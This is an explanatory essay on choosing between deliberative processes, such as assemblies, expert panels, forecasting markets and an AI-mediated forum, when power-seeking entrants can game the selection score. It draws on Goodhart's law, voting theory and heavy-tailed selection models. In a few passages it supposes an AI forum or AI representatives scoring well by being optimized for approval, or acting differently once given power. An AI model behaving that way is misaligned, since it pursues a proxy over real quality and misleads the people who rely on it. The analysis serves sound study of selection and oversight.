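# Choosing between deliberative processes when entrants can game the criterion

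## What does it mean to choose between ways of deliberating, and why would anyone game the choice?

A deliberative process is a set way for several people, or several AI systems, to reason together and reach a conclusion. Examples include citizens' assemblies, expert committees and forecasting markets. An institution facing a hard question can often choose among several processes, and sometimes it gives the chosen one the power to decide. The institution cannot directly observe how well a process will reason once it has that power, so it has to rely on some visible sign, such as a careful procedure or a good record. People who want the power can make that sign look better without improving the reasoning.

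Several cities and companies already face choices of this kind. *When the Heat Meets Democracy* (Tamara Ehs, 2026) reports that Brussels, Copenhagen, Milan and Vienna have turned to assemblies of randomly selected residents on climate policy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have experimented with democratic processes for decisions about their AI systems, and proposes a scale for how much power such a process holds.

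### A city and four entrants

Suppose a city on a river must decide, over the next ten years, where to build flood defences, which streets to give up to the water and who pays. Every councillor has a district to protect, so the council resolves to give binding authority over the whole matter to one outside process. Four apply:

- A citizens' assembly, in which residents drawn by lot hear evidence, discuss it and vote. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has set up a real one. The City of Cambridge described the draw in *City Announces Civic Assembly Members Following October 5 Lottery Selection* (2026): a public lottery produced a panel of 40 residents, balanced by gender, age, neighbourhood, race and ethnicity, housing status, education and experience with gun violence.
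- An expert panel of hydrologists, engineers and economists, whom a university institute nominates.
- A forecasting market, in which traders bet on a measurable result, such as the flood damage that would follow if the city built a particular wall. The city then carries out the option with the best forecast. Economists call this arrangement futarchy.
- An AI-mediated forum, in which any number of residents write down their opinions and a language model drafts statements that as many of them as possible can accept.

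The council is the selector, the party that decides which process gets power. Each process, together with its sponsors, is an entrant. The criterion is the rule or score the council uses to rank entrants. Quality, which the council cares about but cannot observe, is how well a process will reason about floods once it is in charge.

A company that owns building land on the flood plain would want a friendly process to win, and would not much care whether that process reasons well. An entrant under its control would be a power-seeking entrant. Gaming is effort that raises an entrant's score without raising its quality. If control of the flood programme is worth 50 million to the company, raising its favourite's chance of winning by two percentage points is worth a million, so the company will game the criterion whenever it can gain those two points for less.

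Optimization pressure is how hard someone or something pushes a score up. The company's million is one source. The council adds another when it picks the top scorer from many candidates, even if none of them has spent anything.

### What the council can go by

Some criteria are based on features of the procedure, such as whether the organisers drew members by lot, whether both sides presented evidence, and how many days the members had. These criteria are attractive because an outsider can check them before the process has decided anything, but they are less closely tied to results. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, looks back on more than three decades of public deliberation and finds that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that have no effect, while more modest processes sometimes change policy. Binding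 authority would fix this particular failure, because the council could no longer shelve the recommendations, but it would not show whether they were good.

The council could look at past results instead. In 2025 Optimism, a blockchain network that hands out grants to software projects, compared a forecasting market with its usual expert council. Each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and the choices were judged by how much money users had deposited in them on Optimism's family of blockchains about three months later. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market's picks finished ahead by about $32.5 million. But two projects were on both lists, so the gap depended on the other three on each, and most of it came from a single project that the experts had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also picked the worst performer of all. Its traders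 had forecast that deposits in their five choices would rise by about $239 million, but the actual rise was roughly $31 million. A member of the expert council objected that the experts had worked from little more than names on a spreadsheet and that a random draw would have made a better comparison. Optimism answered that the experts had been free to gather information as they usually do. A flood programme would provide even less evidence, since serious floods are rare.

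The remaining kind of criterion is approval, where the council asks participants, the public, outside experts or the other entrants what they think of a process. Researchers have judged AI mediation largely in this way. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that looks for common ground in a group. One model writes a batch of candidate statements, for example 32, from the members' submitted opinions. Another predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, shows the group the winner, collects written criticisms and repeats the procedure. Participants endorsed the resulting statements more than those written by human mediators.

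That is a real achievement, but it makes it harder for the city to compare the entrants. The developers trained the ranking model on participants' rankings and the writing model on statements that participants had rated highly. If the council also scores entrants by endorsement, the AI forum has already been optimized for the council's criterion, and every statement it issues has won a further contest for endorsement. The assembly and the panel have had no comparable training. A higher approval score for the forum might therefore reflect better deliberation or more practice at writing sentences people like.

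The three kinds often appear together. Ovadya and colleagues list thirteen dimensions for judging a democratic system, including representation, informed participants, robustness to strategic behaviour and public acceptance of the system's legitimacy. They sensibly separate acceptance from the quality of the process, because people can accept a poor process and reject a good one. None of the thirteen dimensions measures how the system's earlier decisions turned out.

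### Why choosing a process differs from choosing a policy

When the council chooses a process, it accepts a long series of decisions that nobody has made yet, so it cannot check them before voting as it could check the plans and costs of a flood wall. How much it commits to depends on the terms. On the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, a process at level 1 only informs the authority. At level 2, its decisions take effect unless the authority vetoes them through a procedure it set in advance, and at level 3 they bind. At level 4, the binding process starts automatically whenever a stated condition arises. At level 5, the democratic system also decides when and how such processes run. One institution can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation, is at level 4 for individual posts and level 1 for general policy advice. The city is offering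 level 3 or 4, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that raising a deficient system to a higher level can bind an authority to a badly made decision.

A process with enough power can also change the terms on which it holds that power. The assembly might vote to extend its mandate, or the panel might improve its record by redefining what counts as flood damage. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, treat this as a central feature of collective decisions over time, since today's decisions settle the rules and the distribution of power for tomorrow's. The council's choice of a criterion is also such a decision, which opens a regress of choosing how to choose. For the landowning company, the chance to influence the rules makes winning worth more than the flood programme alone.

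The winning process may also work differently after it is chosen. A sponsor may keep up an expensive standard during the trial and drop it afterwards. The process can also change without any bad faith from the sponsor, because power alters who takes part and why. A market that only forecasts rewards traders for being right. Once its prices decide who gets a grant or a wall, traders can profit by moving the decision. Optimism names this as one possible reason its forecasts ran so high, along with the use of play money, which meant traders had no real money at risk. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would deliberate in good faith with the Habermas Machine if real political stakes were involved. They add that participants who misstate their opinions could skew its statements, and that some might learn how through repeated use. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that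 deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read, write and return. If the forum used such representatives, the council would also have to ask whether their conduct would change once the forum had power.

### Four ways a score comes apart from quality

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he made the original remark that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that usually share the name. They write G for the true goal and M for the metric, and imagine a regulator who accepts only cases where M exceeds some threshold. In the city, G is quality, M is the score and the regulator is the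 council.

The regressional variant requires only measurement error. In the simplest model, M equals G plus random noise, so a case with a very high M probably has both a high G and large positive noise. Suppose the council chooses among a dozen forecasting markets and takes the one with the best record on earlier floods. That market is probably better than average, but it has probably also been lucky, and the luck will not carry over. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is fairly mild in their model, where high scorers are still better on average than low scorers. Other kinds of error can make it worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tails of the error distribution determine whether optimizing a metric too far is merely useless or harmful.

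Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between M and G no longer holds. The selector may have learned a simplified relationship that was accurate only for ordinary scores, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. This could happen in the AI forum. The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of at most five people, and the statements they endorsed were also informative. Tessler and colleagues caution that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. For example, ten thousand residents could all endorse a statement that the city should protect its people from floods without deciding which streets to give up.

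In the causal variant, the council's own intervention makes the sign unreliable. Suppose the council has noticed that assemblies that sat for many days wrote better reports, perhaps because committed members both stayed longer and worked harder. If it now requires every assembly to sit for ten days, sitting time goes up but commitment doesn't, so the number of days no longer predicts the quality of the report. It would still have predicted quality to some extent if the council had only selected the assemblies that chose to sit longest.

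In adversarial Goodhart, another agent has its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is M = G + X, where X is something besides quality that raises the score. An agent who knows this looks for cases that have a high X and also serve the agent's interest, and promotes them. The landowning company could survey twenty research groups, find the few that both publish a great deal and favour building on flood plains, and pay for their bids. If the council chooses by counting publications, it will then give power to a group that favours the company's interest, even though the company has falsified nothing.

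Incentives from the regulator can produce the same result, as in the perhaps legendary story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and got cobra breeders. A city that paid the forum's operator by the number of participants would give the operator a reason to add fake ones. Optimism's contest shows how inflated the number could be, although nobody there was paying for a headcount. Optimism filtered out 4,122 suspected bots and kept 430 forecasters, so the raw count was more than ten times the filtered one.

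*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what Goodhart's law was about. The first objection has some force, because Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that adversaries work through the other mechanisms. The label therefore shows that an adversary broke the score, but not how. That is still useful to the council because an adversary, unlike random noise, will try again after the rule changes.

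### Selection without any cheating

A flawed score can reward entrants for avoiding hard questions whether or not they mean to game it, so the council can choose badly even when every entrant is honest. Suppose thirty organisations offer to run the citizens' assembly, all of them sincere, and the council picks the one whose past participants were most satisfied. Some organisations press assembly members to say which streets should flood, while others, out of kindness, let them avoid the question. Members who avoid it go home happier, so the council will tend to pick an organisation that lets hard questions go unanswered, without anyone having gamed the score.

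Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled a repeated version of this argument in *The natural selection of bad science*. In their model, laboratories test hypotheses and publish what they find. Laboratories that put more effort into each study get fewer false positives but complete fewer studies. At each step, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory that has published a lot, with small variations. Effort declines and the share of false findings in the literature rises, even though the modelled scientists never cheat or plan. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the giraffe's neck, which grew longer over generations because long-necked giraffes left more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched their necks.

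The model has stood up well to checking. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report a new version that Kohrt programmed from the written description before looking at the original code. They found a coding error that had distorted one of the five main figures, but the conclusion held after they corrected it, with the false positive rate still climbing to 0.67. The evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no upward trend despite decades of complaint. This is consistent with careless methods being rewarded, though the model produces a decline in power rather than a flat trend.

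Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, say the mechanism needs only two things in science: a bottleneck in hiring and promotion, and an exploitable metric that helps people get through it. The city picks only one winner, which is a narrow bottleneck, and any of its criteria might be exploitable. If other cities then copy the winner, the selection repeats and the habits that scored well spread.

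Selection of this kind differs from gaming as defined above, because nobody tries to raise a score, and the two need different remedies. The council can deter deliberate gaming with conflict-of-interest rules, audits and penalties. These do nothing about the well-meaning organisation that avoids hard questions, which has no conflict of interest and would pass every audit. Only a better criterion helps there, and it also leaves deliberate gamers less to exploit. Screening out deliberate gamers may still help a good deal. Honest entrants occasionally exploit a loophole by accident, usually only a little, whereas a company with a million to spend will search for one, exploit it fully, and look for another when the council closes it. How much screening achieves depends on how common accidental exploitation is, and the council will seldom know that in advance.

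### When is a score informative?

For the council's purposes, a score is informative if entrants with higher scores have higher quality on average. This has to be true of entrants who apply knowing what the prize is and, usually, how the council will judge them. It also has to be true near the top of the ranking, where the winner comes from. A relationship that held only among processes nobody was competing to empower is of little help. At a minimum, the criterion should do better on average than a random draw among the applicants, or the resources everyone spent competing are wasted. The question is whether any sign of quality can meet that standard under so much competitive pressure, and under what conditions.

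## Can a group use its own decision rule to choose the rule?

The council in the flood city has to vote on its four entrants, and the winner may depend on the voting method. The council could pick the entrant with the most first choices, hold a runoff between the top two, or award points for each place in a councillor's ranking. Councillors who can guess which entrant each method favours will disagree about the method too. They then need another vote to settle that disagreement, and that vote also needs a method.

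Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, called this a problem of "infinite regression". People cannot judge whether to leave a matter to collective decision until they know the decision rule, but choosing the rule is itself a collective decision. They escaped the regress by assuming unanimity at the highest, constitutional level, since a change that everybody accepts needs no further rule to justify it. They used unanimity mainly to test whether a change of rules is an improvement, and they admitted that getting everyone's consent takes considerable time and effort. In the city, a unanimity requirement could also let one councillor friendly to the landowning company block every proposal until the others accepted the company's favourite.

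Another response is to look for a rule that selects itself when the group uses it to choose among rules. The group then doesn't need a higher-level rule to make that choice. Economists have studied this test closely, and their results are connected to an older theorem about gaming.

### Voting rules and false rankings

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the older theorem, known as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, in the 1970s. It applies to rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings of three or more options, without using chance, and that let every option win under at least some rankings. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Under these conditions, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which the first choice of one fixed voter always wins. With just two options, a rule can be strategy-proof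 without being a dictatorship. In a simple majority vote, for example, a voter has nothing to gain by supporting the option they like less.

An example from Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* can show how a voter gains by submitting a false ranking. Two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. They use the Borda count, which gives each voter's options 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first place to last. Option b wins with 9 points to 8 for a. But if one of the first two voters moves b to last place, b falls to 6 points and a, that voter's first choice, wins.

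Any ordinary method the council uses to choose among four entrants will therefore sometimes reward a councillor for misreporting. The theorem does not show how often these opportunities occur or how much a councillor would need to know to use them.

### A rule that picks itself

*Self-selective social choice functions verify arrow and gibbard-satterthwaite theorems* (Koray, 2000) made the idea of a self-supporting rule precise. To apply a rule to a list of rules, voters need preferences over rules, which Koray derives from their preferences over outcomes. If R is the full set of voters' rankings and F(R) is the outcome that rule F picks given those rankings, a voter prefers rule F to rule G exactly when they prefer F(R) to G(R). If both rules lead to the same outcome, the voter is indifferent and the tie can be broken either way.

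A rule is self-selective for a given set of rankings and list of rivals if it picks itself over those rivals under at least one way of breaking ties. It is universally self-selective if it does so for every set of rankings and every finite list of rivals.

The three voters above show how a rule can fail to select itself. Suppose they use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and a dictatorship of the first voter. The Borda count leads to b and the dictatorship leads to a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so they choose the dictatorship.

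Koray proved that, with three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective only if it is dictatorial. A rule is neutral if the names of the options make no difference, and unanimous if an option everyone ranks first always wins. A dictatorship is universally self-selective because no other rule can give the dictator a better outcome. Koray also showed that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective exactly when it is strategy-proof and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that removing losing options never changes the winner.

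A list of only two rules shows most easily why ordinary rules fail. Suppose F picks option x. For any other option y, some neutral rule, however odd, picks y from the same rankings. If the group has to choose between F and that rule, its members will vote as they would between x and y. F therefore picks itself only if x would beat y in a two-way vote, and this must hold for every y. Majority voting cannot guarantee this. If three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. A dictatorship avoids the problem because one person's ranking can't form such a cycle.

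Countries usually consider one replacement at a time, as in the referendums on electoral systems in Switzerland (1918), New Zealand (1993) and the United Kingdom (2011). *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) proves that limiting the test to such two-way contests doesn't change which rules pass. It also finds that if there is always an option that beats each of the others in a two-way majority vote, the Condorcet rule, which picks that option, is the only self-selective rule that is unanimous and treats all voters and all options alike. *Hyper-stable social welfare functions* (Lainé, Ozkes and Sanver, 2015) reports a similar result for rules that produce a whole ranking instead of a single winner. No points-based rule passes its version of the test in general, but a rule built from majority comparisons does.

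### Nineteen councillors and four rules

Koray and Slinko also give an example with 19 voters and four options in which every rule on the list picks itself. Here the voters are councillors and the options are the city's entrants.

| Councillors | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | assembly | market | panel | forum |
| 4 | panel | assembly | market | forum |
| 5 | market | assembly | panel | forum |
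| 6 | forum | panel | assembly | market |

Four familiar rules give four different winners:

- Plurality, which counts only first choices, picks the forum with 6 votes. The market has 5, and the assembly and the panel have 4 each.
- Plurality with a runoff sends the forum and the market to a second round, which the market wins by 13 to 6.
- The Condorcet rule picks the panel, which beats the assembly by 10 to 9, the market by 10 to 9 and the forum by 13 to 6.
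- The Borda count, with three points for a first place, picks the assembly with 36 points. The panel has 33, the market 27 and the forum 18.

Now the councillors vote on which of these rules to use. Each councillor ranks the rules in the same order as the options those rules chose, so those who want the assembly put Borda first and those who want the panel put the Condorcet rule first. The counts are therefore the same as before, and each of the four rules selects itself. For example, Borda wins under Borda with 36 points, and plurality wins under plurality with 6 votes.

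This would happen with any four neutral rules, even absurd ones, that led to four different entrants. The agreement between a rule and its own verdict comes from how the list matches the options. It doesn't show whether the rule is a good way to choose, let alone which entrant would reason well about floods.

The result can also depend on which rules are on the ballot. If someone removes the runoff, a Borda count no longer selects Borda. With three rules left and two points for a first place, the Condorcet rule gets 23 points, Borda 22 and plurality 12. If only two rules remain, all four methods amount to a simple majority vote, and the Condorcet rule beats any of the others. If the council normally used Borda, a company that wanted the expert panel could therefore get it by persuading the clerk to leave the runoff off the ballot, without changing any councillor's mind.

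Self-endorsement is therefore a poor criterion for the council. A dictatorship always passes when its rivals come from Koray's unrestricted list, while reasonable rules such as Borda pass or fail depending on the rankings and their rivals. An entrant whose sponsor controlled all its decisions could easily endorse itself. Failure is also weak evidence against a rule, since by the theorem every neutral, unanimous rule except dictatorship fails in some cases.

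### Limiting the rivals

Koray's test is very demanding because a rule has to pass it against every neutral rule, including ones that no society would consider. Koray and Slinko therefore limit in advance which rules can compete. In their main case, only efficient rules can, meaning rules that never pick an option if there is another that everybody prefers.

Even with this restriction, Koray and Slinko prove that only two kinds of efficient rule pass when there are three or more voters, provided that for every efficient option the list includes a rule that chooses it. One is dictatorship. The other, which they call a Pareto anti-dictatorship, picks the efficient option that a designated voter likes least. They defend it on the grounds that the outcome is always efficient, depends on everyone's rankings, and gives nobody an unfair advantage.

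The rule would still be a strange way to run a city. In the table above, every entrant is somebody's first choice, so all four entrants are efficient. If the designated councillor is one of the four councillors who want the assembly, the rule picks the forum, which 13 of the 19 councillors rank last. That councillor could also easily game the rule by ranking the assembly last, and the assembly would win. The rule prevents unfair advantage only if the designated councillor reports honestly.

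Other restrictions may allow better rules to survive, but somebody has to choose the restriction. Few people would object to excluding inefficient rules, but entry conditions for a real contest are more open to dispute. Requiring every process to have ten years of experience would sound prudent and would probably exclude the AI forum. The landowning company could lobby for conditions that kept out its strongest competitors, or enter near-copies of its own candidate if the conditions allowed that. The council would then need a way to choose the entry conditions, which would restart the regress.

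### Rules that last

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) uses a weaker requirement than beating every rival. In its model, a rule stays in place unless enough voters support a particular replacement.

The group has n voters, who decide between the status quo and a proposed change. A rule is a number s, the votes needed for the change to pass. When voters consider the rule, they don't yet know what they will think of future proposals. Voter i knows only the probability pᵢ of favouring a change. A voter gets 1 if the preferred side wins and 0 otherwise, and can use the probabilities to calculate the expected value Uᵢ(s) of each threshold. A threshold s is self-stable if, for every other threshold s′, fewer than s voters prefer s′:

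#{i : Uᵢ(s′) > Uᵢ(s)} < s

If all voters have the same probability of favouring change, simple majority is self-stable, and it is the only self-stable rule when the number of voters is odd. This is true even if each voter has only a 1% chance of favouring any change. Even such a conservative group would not prefer a higher threshold, because whichever way a future vote splits, each voter is more likely to be in the larger camp than in the smaller one, and so wants the larger camp to win.

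A more varied group may have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters whose probabilities of favouring change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. The first three voters prefer a threshold of 2, the fourth prefers 3, and the fifth prefers 4. If the threshold is 3, the first three have enough votes to lower it to 2, but at 2 the other two have enough votes to raise it back to 3. A threshold of 4 fails because four voters would lower it, and thresholds of 1 and 5 fail because everyone wants to change them.

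Many constitutions avoid this by using a different rule for amendments. Barbera and Jackson write such a constitution as a pair (s, S), where s is the number of votes needed for ordinary decisions and S is the number needed to change s. The pair is self-stable if no replacement for s has the support of S or more voters. They prove that every group has at least one self-stable pair. Simple majority for ordinary decisions with unanimity for amendments is always self-stable. A pair is also self-stable if s is the median of the voters' favourite thresholds and S is at least a majority. In the five-voter group the median is 2. If the group requires three votes to change it, the two voters who want a higher threshold can no longer raise it.

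Groups commonly make ordinary decisions by majority rule and require a two-thirds vote to amend their rules, but this arrangement does not always survive a vote to change it. In one example, 5 of 16 voters almost always oppose change and 11 almost always favour it. The 11 would lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority, and they have just enough votes to meet the two-thirds requirement.

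Until 2000, California's two-thirds requirement for school bond and tax measures was unstable because voters could change it through a ballot proposition that needed only a simple majority. Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55%, passed that year with 53.4% of the vote. It would have failed under either the old requirement or the new one.

Barbera and Jackson state that their aim is "not to say which constitutions are better than others", and a stable rule is not necessarily a good one. Requiring unanimity for amendments makes simple majority stable, but it can also protect a much worse rule, as long as at least one voter objects to each replacement. If the company's favourite won the flood programme under terms that only a unanimous council could change, one friendly councillor would be enough to keep it there. Stability indicates whether the losers are likely to spend the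 next ten years trying to change the rule, which is useful to the council, but it doesn't settle whether the council should be able to take the power back.

### What voters know and what they value

Koray and Slinko assume that voters know one another's preferences. The 19 councillors would need that knowledge to work out which entrant would win under each rule. If they had it, a vote on the rules would become a second vote on the entrants.

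In Barbera and Jackson's model, a vote on the threshold is pointless once people know which side they are on. If enough voters support the change to pass it, they will block any threshold that would stop it. If too few support it, they are also too few to lower the threshold. A vote on the rules is therefore worth holding only while people are still uncertain which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argued that people can accept a rule that will sometimes go against them if they expect to gain from it over time. The landowning company already knows what it wants, so its supporters on the council will not judge the rule with this detachment.

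People may also know their own preferences but not those of others. Jeong and Kim (2023) found that the same pairs of ordinary and amendment rules are stable whether voters' preferences are private or public when they vote on the rule. Barbera and Jackson's assumption that voters' future opinions are independent of one another is harder to drop. They acknowledge that some kinds of correlation would upset their results about which thresholds voters prefer. Councillors' opinions on flood defence are likely to be strongly correlated, because those from low-lying districts will tend to want the same walls.

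The most doubtful assumption may be that voters care only about outcomes. Many people object to dictatorship even when the dictator would give them what they want. *On the stability of procedures and constitutions in social choice theory* (2005), a doctoral thesis, drops the link between preferences over outcomes and preferences over rules. Suppose two people would each rather have the other as dictator. Each, as dictator, would then choose the other's dictatorship, so neither dictatorship is stable. Under Koray's assumption, dictatorship was the only rule sure to select itself, so the theorem depends heavily on what people want from a rule.

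The economist Nicolas Houy also assumes that people value rules for their own sake, but this does not remove the regress either. *A note on the impossibility of a set of constitutions* (Houy 2004) proves that no set of different neutral rules always leads a group to a single stable arrangement. A weaker definition of stability appears to solve the problem, but the problem returns when Houy extends the definition to rules for choosing rules at higher levels. Koray and Slinko accept that voters may have ethical objections to a rule, but argue that immediate consequences also matter and suggest that future work might combine the two.

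In the model in *Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022), some people accept a decision if they like the outcome, some if they approve of the rule, and some if either is true. Suppose the winning side accepts a majority decision because they like the outcome, and the losing side accepts it because they believe in majority rule. Then the whole group accepts the decision, even if the winners don't care about majority rule. The result is much worse if people care only about rules and disagree about them. A group of 20 has ten possible thresholds from simple majority to unanimity, and if each member accepts just one of them, the best choice may satisfy only two people.

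Abramowitz and Mattei consider the fear of an infinite regress unfounded. They argue that real preferences over rules have limited complexity and follow from a few principles, and that hardly anyone would want one type of rule for decisions, a conflicting type for choosing rules, and another for the level above. This is plausible for people who hold such principles sincerely. But the landowning company's preferences are just as simple, because at every level it supports whichever rule leads to its own entrant being chosen. It can also say it supports that rule on principle, and the council would struggle to tell the difference.

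## What happens to a score when the highest scorer wins?

Suppose the council stops looking for a rule that justifies itself and adopts a score. A hundred organisations apply to run the flood programme, and the one with the highest score will get it. How good the winner is likely to be depends on what besides quality affects the score.

A simple model writes each entrant's score S as a sum:

S = Q + G

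Q is the entrant's quality and G is its gaming, the part of the score that doesn't reflect quality. (Manheim and Garrabrant used G for the goal.) Both are fixed before the contest, so entrants in the model don't adjust their gaming to the council's rule, and any harm comes from selection alone.

### A hundred entrants

Suppose quality, Q, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gaming, G, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Their correlation is r. The mean of G can be set to 0 because gaming that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking.

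The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of S is √(1 + s² + 2rs), so the winner's score averages 2.51 times that. Only part of it is quality. An entrant with score S has an expected quality of S(1 + rs)/(1 + s² + 2rs), where 1 + rs is the covariance of quality and score, and 1 + s² + 2rs is the variance of the score. Combining the two steps gives:

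expected quality of the winner = 2.51 × (1 + rs)/√(1 + s² + 2rs)

The fraction is the correlation between quality and score.

| Spread of gaming (s) | Correlation of gaming with quality (r) | Correlation of score with quality | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.47 |

When gaming is unrelated to quality, it wastes much of the council's effort but doesn't make the council favour worse applicants. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows that if ρ is the correlation between score and quality, a share ρ² of the winner's lead comes from quality and the rest from gaming. With s = 3, quality accounts for a tenth of the lead. The winner scores about 7.94 above average, of which 0.79 is quality. That is still better than a random draw, and the winner's expected quality rises as more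 organisations apply.

In the last row, the winner is worse on average than an entrant drawn at random. An entrant with quality Q has average gaming of rsQ, so its average score is (1 + rs)Q. When rs is −1.5, an entrant that is one unit better scores half a unit lower on average, so the council favours worse entrants when it picks the highest scorer. Adding entrants lowers the winner's expected quality further, from about −0.19 with 4 entrants to −0.47 with 100 and −0.61 with 1,000.

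Power-seeking entrants could make r negative in several ways. A sponsor that spends money on polishing its bid has less to spend on hydrologists. The landowning company, which doesn't much care how well its preferred entrant reasons, has more to gain from winning than a university institute with a sound panel, and the institute may have scruples about exaggerating. But r could also be positive, since a rich and well-run organisation may have both better engineers and better publicists. With s = 3 and r = +0.5, the winner's expected quality is 1.74.

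A negative r does harm only if it is below −1/s. This can't happen if gaming varies less than quality, because s is then below 1 and −1/s is below −1, the lowest possible correlation. The council can therefore protect itself without making gamers honest, by narrowing the differences in how much entrants game. For example, it could give every applicant the same help with its bid.

### Rare, very large gains

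Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Among draws more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 are more than 5 above it. In a power law where the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, about half of the draws above 4 are also above 5, and about half of those above 40 are also above 50.

The power law has a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by eᵗˣ, grows without limit as x increases, so the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Distributions that don't meet this definition, such as the normal, are light-tailed.

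The gains from gaming could easily have a heavy tail. Most tricks, such as a glossier brochure, add a little to a score, while a rare one, such as an army of fake participants, may add far more. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models the best of K attempts to raise a score when the gains follow a power law. If the chance of a gain larger than x falls as 1/x³, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the typical best gain from about 5 times the minimum gain to about 24 times. For a normal distribution, the same increase in attempts raises the expected maximum only from 2.51 to 3.85 standard deviations above the mean.

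A small example shows what this does to the winner. Suppose 999 applicants in 1,000 don't game at all, and the remaining one has found a loophole so large that it wins whenever it applies. If several have found loopholes, the largest loophole wins. Applicants with loopholes have average quality. The winner's expected quality is then:

- 1.52 with 10 applicants
- 2.27 with 100
- 1.19 with 1,000
- almost exactly 0 with 10,000

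Choosing from a larger field helps at first, because the best honest applicant gets better. But as the field keeps growing, it will almost certainly include someone who can exploit a loophole in the scoring, and then picking the highest scorer works no better for the council than picking at random.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) compares what a very high score usually consists of under light and heavy tails. With light tails, it usually combines a fair amount of quality with a fair amount of error, because an extreme amount of either would be too improbable. With heavy tails, it is usually almost all quality or almost all error, and it is almost all error if error has the heavier tail.

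Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about this. They raise the minimum score instead of enlarging the field, which has a similar effect because the winner of a larger field has a higher score. Both theorems assume that gaming and quality are independent. If gaming has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected quality of entrants who meet the minimum eventually falls back to the average of the whole field as the minimum rises. If the tail of gaming is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality grows without limit.

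A reader of Thomas and Kwa's essay objected that "catastrophic" was a strange word for a result no worse than not selecting. The objection is fair for a council that would otherwise have drawn lots, but the contest would still have cost the entrants a great deal of money without improving the council's choice.

### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out in more detail what happens on the way to these limits. In their simplest cases, gaming is independent of quality, and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the quality of a random draw averages 0.5.

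If gaming follows an exponential distribution, expected quality rises with the bar until the bar reaches 1, above which nobody can clear it on quality alone. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so however much gaming an entrant needed to clear the bar, the average excess over that amount is the same. Raising the bar further therefore doesn't change expected quality, which stays at about 0.90 if average gaming is a tenth of the range of quality, and at about 0.58 if it equals the whole range.

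With power-law gaming, expected quality rises, falls sharply and returns to 0.5. The more gaming an entrant needs to clear a bar, the further it overshoots on average. For a power law whose density falls as x to the power −3.5, entrants of quality 0 that clear a bar of 10 score about 16.7 on average, while those of quality 1 score 16. Among entrants that clear the bar, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

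El-Mhamdi and Hoang speak of a weak Goodhart's law when the correlation between score and quality among top scorers is close to zero, and of a strong one when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look mainly at expected quality instead, and distinguish these outcomes as the bar rises:

- **No Goodhart:** the score stays correlated with quality among top scorers, and expected quality approaches its maximum.
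- **Benign:** the correlation among top scorers fades to zero, but expected quality still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** expected quality stays below some level short of the maximum.
- **Strong:** expected quality approaches its minimum.

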